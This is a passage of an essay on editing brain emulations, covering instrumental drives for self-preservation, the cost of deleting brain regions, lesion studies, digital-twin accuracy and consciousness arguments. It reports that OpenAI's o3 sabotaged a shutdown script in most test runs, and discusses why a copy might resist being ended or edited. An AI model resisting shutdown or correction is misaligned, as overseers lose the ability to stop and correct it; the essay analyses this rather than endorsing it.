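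Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argue that survival is useful for almost any goal. An emulated lawyer who cared only about finishing a contract would have a reason to stop the firm from shutting her down halfway through, even if she had no fear of death.

Let p₁ be the chance that her goal succeeds if she continues, p₀ the chance if she ends, V the value she places on success and c the cost of resisting. She has a reason to resist if

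(p₁ − p₀)V > c.

This assumes that her goal can still be affected after she stops existing, that nobody else will pursue it equally well, that she can resist, and that she will act on this kind of reasoning.

Ending a spur, a copy made for a short task, usually has little effect on whether the task gets done, because another copy can finish it. Bostrom similarly argues that software able to duplicate itself need not care much about preserving any particular copy. A spur still has a reason to resist ending if it knows something the other copies don't. For example, if a lawyer's spur discovers just before it is due to end that a clause in a contract is void, the next copy may miss the problem unless the spur leaves a note. The firm can easily give it time to do that. But a note wouldn't help if the spur wants to see the lawyer's husband again itself, because another copy's evening with him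 wouldn't satisfy that wish.

An emulated lawyer may have a stronger reason to resist being edited than being ended. If one short-lived copy ends, other copies will pursue the same goals, but if the firm edits every copy, perhaps nobody will. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to show that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, but would have no general tendency to preserve themselves. An emulation's desires wouldn't be random, however, because it would start with a human's, and most humans want to live.

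S.M.'s case gives some reason to doubt that people act so consistently on their goals, because she knew the snakes were dangerous and approached them anyway. But the attacks on her life upset and angered her, even though she hadn't been afraid, so someone who isn't afraid can still object to being killed.

AI systems, which have no amygdala, also provide some evidence. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in only 7 of 100. The model may have been trying to finish its task, or it may have been imitating human behaviour in its training data. Either way, the large effect of the instruction suggests that a mind may resist less if stopping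 on request is part of its task. Many people already work this way. A lawyer normally hands over her files when a client dismisses her, even if she thinks her replacement will do a worse job.

### What could be cut

For an emulation that works only in virtual reality, bodily pain and related reflexes seem the safest to remove. The firm could probably also prevent panic about suffocation by supplying the right signals instead of deleting a brain region. Removing fear of outside threats would be much riskier, because that fear may support the lawyer's caution about losses, her sense of shame and her ability to recognise a thief. If the firm wanted her calmer, it would do better to reduce her anxiety slightly and check whether she still noticed bad clauses.

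No known edit to an emulated lawyer would remove only her wish to go on existing. A firm that uses spurs, which are copies run for a short task and then ended, could instead choose lawyers who already see the end of a copy as forgetting an afternoon. It could also let each spur leave notes for the next and offer retirement to any that changed their minds. If a lawyer still believed that ending the copy would kill her, removing her fear might leave her objection in place but make it harder to notice.

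## Discarding parts of the brain that work does not need

The edits described so far would leave the contract lawyer's brain almost the same size, and the firm would still pay to simulate all of it. Much of that brain, such as the parts that keep her balanced on a bicycle, has no obvious role in drafting contracts. Module removal, which means deleting whole functional parts, might make her cheaper to run as well as easier to manage.

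In Hanson's economy, competition pushes an emulation's wage down towards the cost of its hardware, so an emulation that needs less hardware can underbid the rest. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em* argued that even a small improvement of this kind could win a whole industry. Suppose researchers produce an emulation that does the same work with 10% less processing power, and charge 5% of its wages for a licence. Employers still save money, and the researchers collect their 5% until someone produces a more efficient emulation.

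### How much Hanson would cut

In *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that for many jobs one might cut 50% to 90% of an em's brain before its work suffered too much. He compares the brain to the chemistry of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The extra enzymes take resources to produce, but they make useful new combinations easier to find. Hanson thinks the brain similarly has a large set of mental tools that it can connect in many ways. People use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, so an em that did only one job would leave many of these tools unused.

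He illustrates this with a toy circuit that has sixteen logic gates between four inputs and four outputs. He says that four gates can produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, and that the other twelve only help evolution get from one useful circuit to another. If so, a finished circuit could lose 75% of its gates. But four gates can't be enough if each has two inputs, because there are 2⁶⁴ possible mappings and at most 2⁵² ways to choose and wire four such gates. Brains may still have spare capacity, but the example doesn't support any particular percentage.

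The comparison also gives a reason to keep the unused parts. If a brain needs them to take on new tasks, an emulated lawyer without them might draft today's contracts well but be unable to learn next year's law. That wouldn't matter for a spur, a short-lived copy that might last an hour. The firm could keep one complete lawyer who goes on learning and remove parts only from her spurs.

### The cerebellum and the hypothalamus

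How much a deletion saves depends on what is expensive to simulate. Suppose the cost of running an emulation is

C = aN + bS,

where N is the number of neurons, S is the number of synapses, and a and b are the costs of updating one of each. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, ran a model of one with 68 billion spiking neurons on a Japanese supercomputer. If neurons accounted for nearly all the cost, deleting the cerebellum would save about 80%.

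Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have few connections. If each has about 300 synapses, the cerebellum has about 21 trillion, compared with roughly 150 trillion in the cortex, so deleting the cerebellum would remove about 12% of their combined total. The number of synapses probably affects the computing power a detailed model needs more than the number of neurons does, because synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one.

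The savings from removing a drive are much smaller. The hypothalamus contains many of the cells involved in the three drives but occupies only about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the brain. It also seems to have only a small share of the brain's neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, which leaves roughly one billion for everything outside the cortex and cerebellum. *All brains are made of this* groups the hypothalamus with these remaining regions, which also include the rest of the diencephalon, the brainstem and the striatum.

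The savings below use the 2026 memo's price of $40,000 an hour for a whole emulation.

| Part deleted | Share of running cost | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, if neurons set the cost | About 80% | About $32,000 |
| Cerebellum, if synapses set the cost | About 12% | About $4,800 |
| Whole hypothalamus, if volume sets the cost | About 0.3% | About $120 |
| One cell type making up 1% of the hypothalamus | About 0.003% | About $1 |

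These figures are rough. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the number of neurons in a human brain could be between 61 and 99 billion. But no plausible correction would make a drive expensive to simulate. If an edit made the lawyer 2% more productive, it would be worth about $800 an hour by the same measure, hundreds of times more than the computing it saved. So a firm that removed a drive would do so to change her behaviour.

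A brain part's size is also a poor guide to how much depends on it. In Overcoming Bias' *How Good 99% Brains?*, Hanson distinguishes a program's use of hardware from its lines of code. Deleting the small routines that account for 1% of hardware use could cripple the program, because they may contain much of what its programmers had to work out. He thinks brain volume is more like hardware use. The hypothalamus, with its many specialised cell types, may be one such collection of small routines, whereas the cerebellum consists mostly of a few cell types repeated billions of times. An employer trying to save money would therefore look at removing large, repetitive parts, but changing behaviour would require cutting into small, intricate ones.

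### Living without a cerebellum

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and some of them can walk and talk. Rafal Smigrodzki, who argued with Hanson about modular brains, wrote in a March 2016 mailing-list thread that people born this way have no significant cognitive problems, and inferred that thinking doesn't need a cerebellum (Smigrodzki 2016, *sciam blog article*).

*Small but Mighty*, a review of common mistakes about the cerebellum, treats it as a myth that people born without one function normally. Every well-studied case involved problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with thinking, such as delayed language and low measured intelligence. The evidence is limited because many people with the condition die young. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that the few reports on living patients are inconsistent,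 and that most patients have small remnants of the cerebellum.

A person with a malformed cerebellum can do some kinds of work. *Case Report* describes a Japanese woman who had worked in factories and learned of her malformation only at 65, during a medical check-up. Doctors measured her IQ at 70, though she had noticed her memory getting worse the year before.

The lawyer would lose a working cerebellum as an adult, which none of these people did. Smigrodzki himself mentioned that large cerebellar injuries in adults disrupt thinking in general. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum, many of whom had trouble with planning and abstract reasoning. Deleting the lawyer's cerebellum would save her firm 12% of her running cost, but it could easily reduce her work by more than that.

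### Half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of a child's cerebral hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy. In 2004 Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children who had this operation. They could compare IQ before and after surgery for 53 of the children, and the scores of 34 changed by less than 15 points. However, many had low scores before surgery, and the hemisphere that surgeons removed was already diseased.

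Some patients do very well after losing a hemisphere. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost one in childhood and still had good language skills. The networks in the remaining hemisphere were laid out much as they are in healthy people, but the links between networks were stronger. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested about 40 patients on recognising words and faces. The patients averaged more than 80% correct, though healthy people did better.

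These patients are the best evidence for Hanson's remark that losing half a brain might not greatly reduce performance. But a child's remaining hemisphere has years to take over the missing one's work, and adults recover less. In 1966 Aaron Smith described a 47-year-old man who had lost his left hemisphere in surgery for a tumour. He recovered some speech, but far too little to practise law.

Copying someone who had the operation as a child would avoid this problem. Her remaining hemisphere would already do the work of two, and based on the synapse figures above, her emulation would cost about 44% less to run than a whole one. But the firm would have to find an excellent contract lawyer among the very few people who had the operation as children.

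The surgery leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem in place, so these patients can show how far one half of the cortex can replace the other, but not how well a person works without a drive.

### People who reason well and decide badly

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can impair everyday decisions even when it appears to dull feeling and spare reasoning. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as E.V.R., who lost much of this region when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests and could talk sensibly about moral and financial problems. But he went bankrupt in a reckless business venture, could not keep a job and took hours over trivial choices such as where to eat.

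Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1994) designed a card game to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. Players choose from four decks. In two of them, each card pays $100, but penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so the player loses $250. In the other two, each card pays $50, but penalties total $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250. Healthy players gradually move to the second pair, while patients with this damage tend to stay with the first. In a 1997 experiment, some patients could say which decks were bad and still chose from them.

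Damasio's explanation is that emotion normally helps people decide. The thought of a bad deck brings back a trace of the bodily feeling that went with earlier losses, and this steers the player away, sometimes before she can say why. Patients with the damage don't get this feeling when they consider a bad deck.

Other researchers dispute this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began choosing them, so they may not have needed an unconscious warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks start with several wins, so players first learn that these decks are good and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that losses appeared at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy people. On this view, the patients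 have trouble reversing something they have learned.

Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that conscious knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because some patients had the knowledge but didn't use it. They also suggested that people may need emotional signals to change their minds. The reordered decks are strong evidence that reversal matters in this game, but they don't show why the patients find reversal hard.

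Both explanations should worry an employer who hopes to delete a region associated with emotion but keep the legal reasoning. If Damasio is right, the lawyer might lose her sense that something about a deal is wrong. If Fellows and Farah are right, she might spot a dishonest client at the first meeting but go on trusting one who became dishonest after years of honesty. A test of her drafting alone would not detect either problem. Tumours and surgery also damage neighbouring tissue and passing fibres, so a more precise deletion might do less harm, but nobody yet knows which cells to spare.

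### Whether intelligence is one simple algorithm

Injuries show that the brain has parts, but not how easily an editor could separate them. Smigrodzki thought the cortex would be fairly easy to understand, and argued in the March thread that it runs much the same learning procedure everywhere and that most of its complexity comes from what a person has learned. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this kind of theory with the evolutionary psychologists' view that the mind is made of specialised modules.

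Smigrodzki also argued that general intelligence resides in the cortex, because damage to particular areas of it removes particular abilities, such as arithmetic or speech, and because the cortex varies far more among primates than the brainstem does. He guessed that the genetic change from chimpanzee to human intelligence might be as little as nine kilobytes of code. Hanson had already objected that even if much of the brain is simple, the rest may not be, and that a small part could still take a long time to replace. In June, when Smigrodzki argued that a self-organising brain needs only a few principles, Hanson replied that statistical software also learns from data, yet nobody can easily figure out how an old statistical program works from its compiled code.

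The two men disagree less about drives than it seems. Smigrodzki thought the midbrain and everything below it were hardwired and tangled, and much of the machinery for drives is in or near those regions. So even if he is right about the cortex, fear and sexual desire would be no easier to remove.

Smigrodzki also thought those lower parts were unimportant for intelligence because they exist to manage the gut. But he accepted that a large enough injury to the brainstem causes unconsciousness, and compared the region to a computer's power supply. Anyone editing an emulation would have to keep at least the part of the brainstem needed for consciousness.

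Smigrodzki expected general AI to arrive long before anyone uploaded a mouse. AI's lead over emulation by late 2026 supports him and shows that general learning methods can produce skilled work without a hypothalamus. But the lawyer's cortex learned with the help of a hypothalamus, and it might not keep working if the hypothalamus were removed. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates could change Hanson's mind about intelligence, but he reads the research as showing several modest improvements instead.

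### Minds that want only to work

In *Book Review*, Alexander worries about where all this cutting would end. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and one of its customers wants to drive a child to football practice. The company then replaces each of them with software or a machine, raising its profits each time. Eventually it makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other companies like it, and nobody wants anything from it.

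Alexander takes this "Ascended Economy" from the writer Nick Land, who welcomes it. He thinks Hanson's ems are an early stage of the same process, because these workers have already lost their bodies and the ordinary ability to have children. Employers would next remove their leisure, sexuality and any stray thoughts, using the stimulant-like edits and reward control described earlier. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and one with no people in it.

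Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and he said this doesn't depend much on their motivation. Letting their minds wander helps people find problems and opportunities they would miss while focused. He made the same case for love and sex, which can help people form and keep relationships. His example was Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who wrote long essays in his spare time. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make Alexander substantially more productive, and thought many copies of him, much as he was, would be in demand in an em economy.

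Editing out the need for breaks would gain less for ems than for people, because copying already removes much of the need for rest. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest. Someone who works for an hour therefore ends it about 6% below her best and needs six minutes to recover. A spur copy that starts rested and ends after an hour never needs those six minutes. Its performance over the hour averages only about 3% below its best, so an employer could gain at most about 3% by deleting fatigue.

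Hanson's example of Alexander doesn't answer the moral objection, because a man who works hard but could stop is different from one whose employer has made him unable to want to stop. Hanson's reply is more convincing as a prediction about jobs like the lawyer's, in which trust and unexpected problems matter. He gives much less reason to expect employers to leave workers' minds alone when they can measure the whole of a task in an hour.

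### Cells that keep what they no longer need

Hanson has another reason to expect human features to last, even wasteful ones. In *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?* on Overcoming Bias, he points out that each animal cell keeps most of what it would need to live alone. It has its own outer barrier and sensors, and it makes almost everything for itself. A large organism without this duplication might be far more efficient. But the parts of a cell are so well adapted to one another that evolution would almost have to start again to find a replacement, and it hasn't found one in half a billion years.

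Hanson thinks human minds may survive in the same way. Programmers usually keep memory separate from processing, but the brain mixes the two, and it also mixes learning with doing. This mixing makes the brain hard to redesign, though each of its tools is useful for many tasks. Hanson expects future employers to reuse the whole system with modest changes, particularly for law, management and planning. He thinks the networks for conscious thought and mind-wandering may change least.

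In the essay on cells, Hanson says that almost any task, even a very simple one, takes a whole brain because the brain isn't modular. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that 50% to 90% of the brain could be cut. Both claims could be true only if much of the brain were idle during a given job and an editor could find and remove the idle parts without disturbing the rest. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that an editor could do this.

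Readers of Overcoming Bias objected to the comparison with cells because evolution can usually make only small changes that each bring an improvement, while a designer can abandon a whole approach and try another. One reader added that the next hundred years of economic growth should involve more work than all of previous history, so people could redo what evolution did. The reply was that intelligence makes such large changes easier but still not easy, and that staying compatible with a design everyone else uses is often worthwhile.

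Another reader made the better objection that cells in an animal behave very differently from cells living alone. They no longer hunt for food or avoid predators, and many kill themselves when their neighbours signal them to. They have kept their inherited machinery but lost their self-protection, which is close to what the lawyer's employer would like. The defence of Hanson's view in that discussion was that setting aside self-interest might count as a modest change, since people already do it for the groups they belong to.

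Some cells have lost machinery too. A human red blood cell ejects its nucleus as it matures, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen. It can then no longer divide or make new proteins, and it lasts about four months. The body can function with such limited cells because complete cells in the bone marrow keep producing replacements. A firm would be doing the same if it stripped down its spurs but kept one complete emulated lawyer to copy.

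### Buying each ability from someone else

Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). An upload could stop doing arithmetic and buy time on a specialised module whenever it had accounts to do. It could hire another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to examine its goals and run its affairs. More efficient competitors would displace uploads that kept these abilities because they enjoyed using them. Bostrom feared that this could end in an economy with complex and intelligent activity but no conscious beings. He presented this as a possibility to guard against, not as a forecast.

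Alexander's stripped-down worker still has a narrow mind, but Bostrom's upload replaces its mental functions one by one with services it buys, until there may be no mind left that needs those services.

The main obstacle is connecting a purchased module to the rest of the brain. The lawyer's idea of "reasonable notice" is stored in synapses that formed during her own life, and another person's language module couldn't read them directly. Each purchase would need a translator built for her brain, or all brains would need a standard format. She could avoid the problem by sending questions to an outside service in ordinary English, as lawyers already do with AI systems, but the firm would still have to pay for the unused part of her brain or work out how to delete it. If outside services could do most of the job, the firm would save more by doing without her.

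### Why evolution hasn't already removed them

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest judging a proposed change to the human organism by asking why, if it would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. One acceptable answer is that circumstances have changed since our ancestors' time, so a different balance would now work better. Another is that evolution favoured reproduction and we want something else. A third is that evolution could not have produced the change. If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

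Hanson's large cuts do fairly well on the test of whether we can explain why evolution didn't already make them. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, so natural selection strongly favored losing any part that did nothing. But our ancestors needed the same brain to hunt, court and raise children, while a spur, an emulation copied for a short task, may only need to draft a document. Some useful deletions may also have been impossible to make gradually. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't shrink it away gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one step, and an editor could do the same with part of an emulation's brain.

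Self-protection includes several things that evolution kept for different reasons, so the table below tests them separately.

| Drive | Why evolution probably kept it | What changes for an emulation | Does removal pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual desire | It led to children | Copying replaces reproduction | Yes |
| Pair bonds | Partners raised children and helped each other | Only the first reason disappears | Partly |
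| Concern for status | Rank brought mates, food and allies | Rank may still bring work, speed and copies | Only where rivalry wastes effort |
| Bodily pain | It prevented injury | A virtual body needn't be vulnerable | Yes, unless the emulation controls a real machine |
| Fear of threats | It kept people away from predators and enemies | Thieves and bad deals remain | No, though a reduction might |
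| Wish to go on existing | An ancestor who died had no more children | Other copies survive the end of one | For a spur, but not for the last copy |

Bostrom and Sandberg apply their test to some of the same feelings. They list sexual jealousy, status envy, competitiveness and anxiety among those that may have helped our ancestors reproduce but now make people unhappy. Reducing some of these feelings would pass the test, because a change that was bad for reproduction could still be good for the person. But the test concerns the lawyer's well-being, while the firm cares about her work. If she worried less, she might be happier but overlook more problems.

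Passing the test removes only one reason to be suspicious of an edit. The edit could still fail or have side effects that the evolutionary story doesn't cover, so Bostrom and Sandberg would still want proper trials. When several plausible stories conflict, they advise judging the edit under each one, then taking the risk only if the odds are good enough, gathering more evidence, or trying something else. Status is an example. If people evolved a separate wish to outrank others, removing it might do the firm little harm. If that wish is part of a general response to approval, removing it could also take away the lawyer's reason to care what her clients think.

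## Whether an edited emulation is human in structure or only in behaviour

If the firm silenced the cells behind the contract lawyer's fear, nearly every neuron in her emulation would stay the same, but she might start approving clauses she would once have refused. An emulation's structural likeness to a human can therefore differ from its behavioural likeness, and rating each as high or low gives four kinds of system.

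| | Acts much like a human | Acts unlike a human |
|---|---|---|
| Built much like a human brain | A faithful emulation of the lawyer | The same emulation with a few thousand drive cells silenced, so that she never wants to start work |
| Built unlike a human brain | A language model that answers her email in her style | A chess program |

Likeness also depends on who the system is compared with. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes likeness to a particular person from likeness to humans in general. If the firm removed the lawyer's interest in promotion, her emulation would be less like her but still like a human, since some people have never cared about promotion. Moving it outside the human range would take a larger edit or many small ones.

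### A small cut and a large one

In 2005 Serge Luquet and colleagues killed one type of hunger-promoting neuron in mice. A mouse has roughly 10,000 of these cells, or about one in every 7,000 of its neurons. Adult mice that lost these cells soon stopped eating and began to starve, but mice that lost them shortly after birth grew up eating almost normally.

Losing much more of the brain can change behaviour less. Some adults who lost half their cortex in childhood speak well, and some people born with almost no cerebellum can walk and talk. If researchers measured structural likeness by counting matching neurons, the starving mouse would score above 99.9% and an adult missing half the cortex would score far lower.

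A better measure would give more weight to the parts that matter most to behaviour, but nobody knows what the weights should be. The results from newborn mice suggest that the weights also depend on when a part is lost. The lawyer's emulation would be like the adult mice, because her brain developed with every part in place.

### Imitating a person without copying a brain

Researchers have built many "digital twins" of living people, usually by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every such twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. None of these programs contains a model of the person's brain, so they show how closely a program can match someone's behaviour without reproducing the brain's structure.

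*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. A later version of the paper uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The model then predicted their answers to survey questions it hadn't seen.

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers it matched |
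|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| The model, given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The model, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and asking the person again. They didn't help with five economic games played for real money, where the model did no better than a guess of the average choice. The model's choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most.

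Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results from 19 new studies with 1,784 people. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's, so answering 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 counted as 83% accurate. The twins averaged 74.8%. A model given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, one given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged only 0.20.

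### What the average hides

A high score can come from knowing what people in general would answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated this from knowledge of the individual. In simplified form, person i's answer to question j is

y = mⱼ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + e,

where mⱼ is the average answer to the question, aᵢ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, bᵢⱼ is whatever is stable and peculiar to that person on that question, and e is noise. Someone who rates most things highly but can't stand conference calls has a high a and, for conference calls, a very low b.

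Using data from 2,057 people who answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues estimated that b accounts for 54.8% of the variation around the average answers, a for 6.4% and noise for the other 38.8%. The language model recovered about 10% of b, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answers. In all four datasets they examined, guessing the average answer scored better than the model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where low average error often meant only that a model had stayed close to the typical answer.

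Differences in the questions may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the success of the two-hour interviews. The part of b that the model recovered made up 13.4% of the variation around the average on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions. Models seem to infer a person's political attitudes from a description fairly well, and Park and colleagues also asked a good deal about attitudes in their survey. They used a newer model too, so some of the gap may have closed since.

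For the lawyer, b includes the clauses she distrusts and the clients she would drop. An emulation of her would be worth more than one of a typical lawyer mostly because of b.

### Imitations that friends have to judge

A conversation might reveal more than a questionnaire. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained and prompted models on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges then ranked the volunteer's real replies to 60 questions alongside the models' replies. Five strangers, who had read a short profile, ranked some of the imitations above the real replies. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years most often ranked the real replies first. This shows that people who don't know the person are poor judges of an imitation. The study used one volunteer and a small model, so it can't show how well the best current models would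 do.

In *Who are you?* by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), a judge chatted live for up to ten minutes with two hidden participants, the real person and an impostor. In rounds between friends, with no AI, judges identified the real person in 17 of 30. The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Friends and colleagues chose it over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over it in 13 of 20.

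None of these results differs reliably from a coin toss. If friends could pick out the author 65% of the time, the researchers would have needed about 85 rounds to have a good chance of proving it. The human rounds matter more for testing emulations. Friends couldn't reliably tell one another apart in ten minutes, partly because the rules banned personal questions, so passing this test would be weak evidence that an emulation was a good copy.

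### Familiar tasks and new ones

Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier test of the same kind of twin reported 88% accuracy relative to people's agreement with themselves. The twins' raw accuracy was about 72% in that test and 75% in the new studies, so the apparent drop in performance came mostly from a change in the comparison. The earlier test had no baseline for how well a model would do with only demographic facts.

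Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, provides better evidence that familiar and new tasks differ. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other people's answers to the same questions they would test it on, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. In the data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a model fine-tuned on people's earlier answers did worse on new studies, where the part of b that it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation around the average answers.

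Very different mechanisms can give the same answers to the questions someone has thought to ask. If an emulation of the lawyer agrees with her on 300 randomly chosen contracts, the firm can be about 95% confident that it would disagree on fewer than 1% of contracts like those. But the firm learns almost nothing about what the emulation would do if a client offered a bribe.

Edits make this problem worse, because the cells the firm silences may be inactive during every familiar task. An emulation without fear could draft all 300 contracts perfectly and differ from the lawyer only in its response to a threat.

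Structural likeness matters here because a correct copy contains the circuits that would respond to a bribe, even if nobody has tested them, while a program that imitates her style does not. But an emulation's builders have to fit many of its settings to recordings, and they could easily get the settings wrong in a circuit that was inactive during the recordings.

### Four tests for an emulation

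A firm could combine the four tests below, since no single test covers both scales. It would have to collect much of the evidence before the fatal scan.

| Test | What the firm would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activity | Compare the emulation's neurons with recordings from the lawyer's brain | Circuits that were quiet during the recording, and wrong settings that happen to give the right activity |
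| New situations | Have her respond to unusual cases before the scan, twice and some weeks apart, and hide her answers from the builders | Situations nobody thought of, and what she would do rather than say |
| Damage and drugs | Block a receptor or silence a region and compare the effects with what is known in patients | Anything peculiar to her, unless doctors had recorded how she herself reacted |
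| Recognition | Let her husband, friends and colleagues talk to the emulation for weeks | Private thoughts, rare behaviour, and faults they forgive or want to overlook |

The drug test is the best of these at distinguishing an emulation from an imitation. A language model told that it has taken a sedative can write sleepy sentences, but it has no receptors for the drug to act on. An emulation with the right receptors should slow down when given the drug, even if it isn't told. The test can't show whose brain was emulated, because an accurate emulation of somebody else would also pass.

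Brunet proposes a score for recognition. If judges choose between the original and the copy with accuracy p, the copy's likeness is

1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when they do no better than chance and 0 when they are always right. The imitation that friends told apart from the author in 13 of 20 rounds scores 0.70. But chance alone would hold a perfect copy to an average of about 0.82 over 20 rounds, so small trials can't separate a good copy from a perfect one. The score also belongs to a particular judge and a particular length of time. A colleague might notice nothing after an edit to the lawyer's attachments that her husband would notice over dinner.

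Even a perfect copy wouldn't always do what the lawyer would have done, since small disturbances in a brain grow. Brunet therefore suggests comparing which responses each might give, and how often. Nobody can do this fully with a living person, who can't face the same moment twice. But the firm could start 1,000 unedited and 1,000 edited copies from the same state and show them all the same email. If 700 of the unedited copies objected to a clause and only 400 of the edited ones did, the difference would directly measure what the edit changed. The comparison wouldn't reveal any fault carried over from the original scan, because both groups would share it.

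Brunet also conjectures that copying itself could make an emulation less like the original person over time, even without any edits. If the lawyer's copy knew the firm could restore it from a saved state, it might gradually stop behaving like someone who has to live with her mistakes. This would happen only if, among other things, its caution depended on facing consequences and was hard to fake. Nobody has tested the idea on an emulation.

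### Chalmers on replacing neurons one at a time

Passing all four tests wouldn't prove that an emulation has experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that such an emulation probably would have them, and he applied the argument to emulation in *Mind Uploading* (2014).

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one by one with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The patient behaves the same throughout. If the final, wholly artificial brain isn't conscious, consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded, and Chalmers finds both implausible. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or one small part of a neuron, would have ended it. If it faded, the patient would at some stage have seen only in black and white, say, but sincerely described bright colours and noticed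 nothing wrong. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely stays. He holds that it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of.

Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, proposes a reply to the argument but names its reliance on conscious brain activity having a holistic structure as its greatest weakness. Eric Schwitzgebel, as summarised on downes.ca, objects that a patient whose brain is half replaced would insist that nothing had faded whether or not it had, so people who doubt that silicon can be conscious have no reason to believe him.

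Chalmers's argument applies to exact functional duplicates, and an edited emulation is deliberately not an exact duplicate of the person scanned. The argument can still indirectly support the view that an emulation with small edits would be conscious. S.M., the woman without a working amygdala, is presumably conscious, so by the same reasoning a functional duplicate of her brain would be too. An emulation of the lawyer with the same damage would be much like that duplicate. The argument doesn't support the same conclusion about a mind that the firm has redesigned so heavily that no living person's brain is organised the same way.

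### Mandelbaum's doubts

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, questions whether an emulation built from a connectome would have much of a mind. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, which in the roundworm act on every neuron and synapse, so two minds with the same wiring can be in very different states. Mandelbaum asks whether your connectome would duplicate you if you were full of energy and it was sick and sluggish.

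He thinks this leaves defenders of emulation with two options. They can say that the mind depends on organisation below the level of neurons, in which case a copy might need far more detail than anyone will be able to scan soon. Or they can accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which consciousness requires the right living material, so software can't be conscious.

One argument for the biological theory comes from experiments in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter asks about, but only three or four in total when asked for all twelve. The philosopher Ned Block infers that people experience more than they can report. That would be a problem for theories that equate being conscious with being available for report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out Block's theory.

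Mandelbaum then extends the doubt to behaviour. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so emulations without feelings might have no desires. They might then have no beliefs either, since a state counts as a belief partly because it works with desires to produce action. In that case, the emulations would only calculate, and nobody would know how to motivate them.

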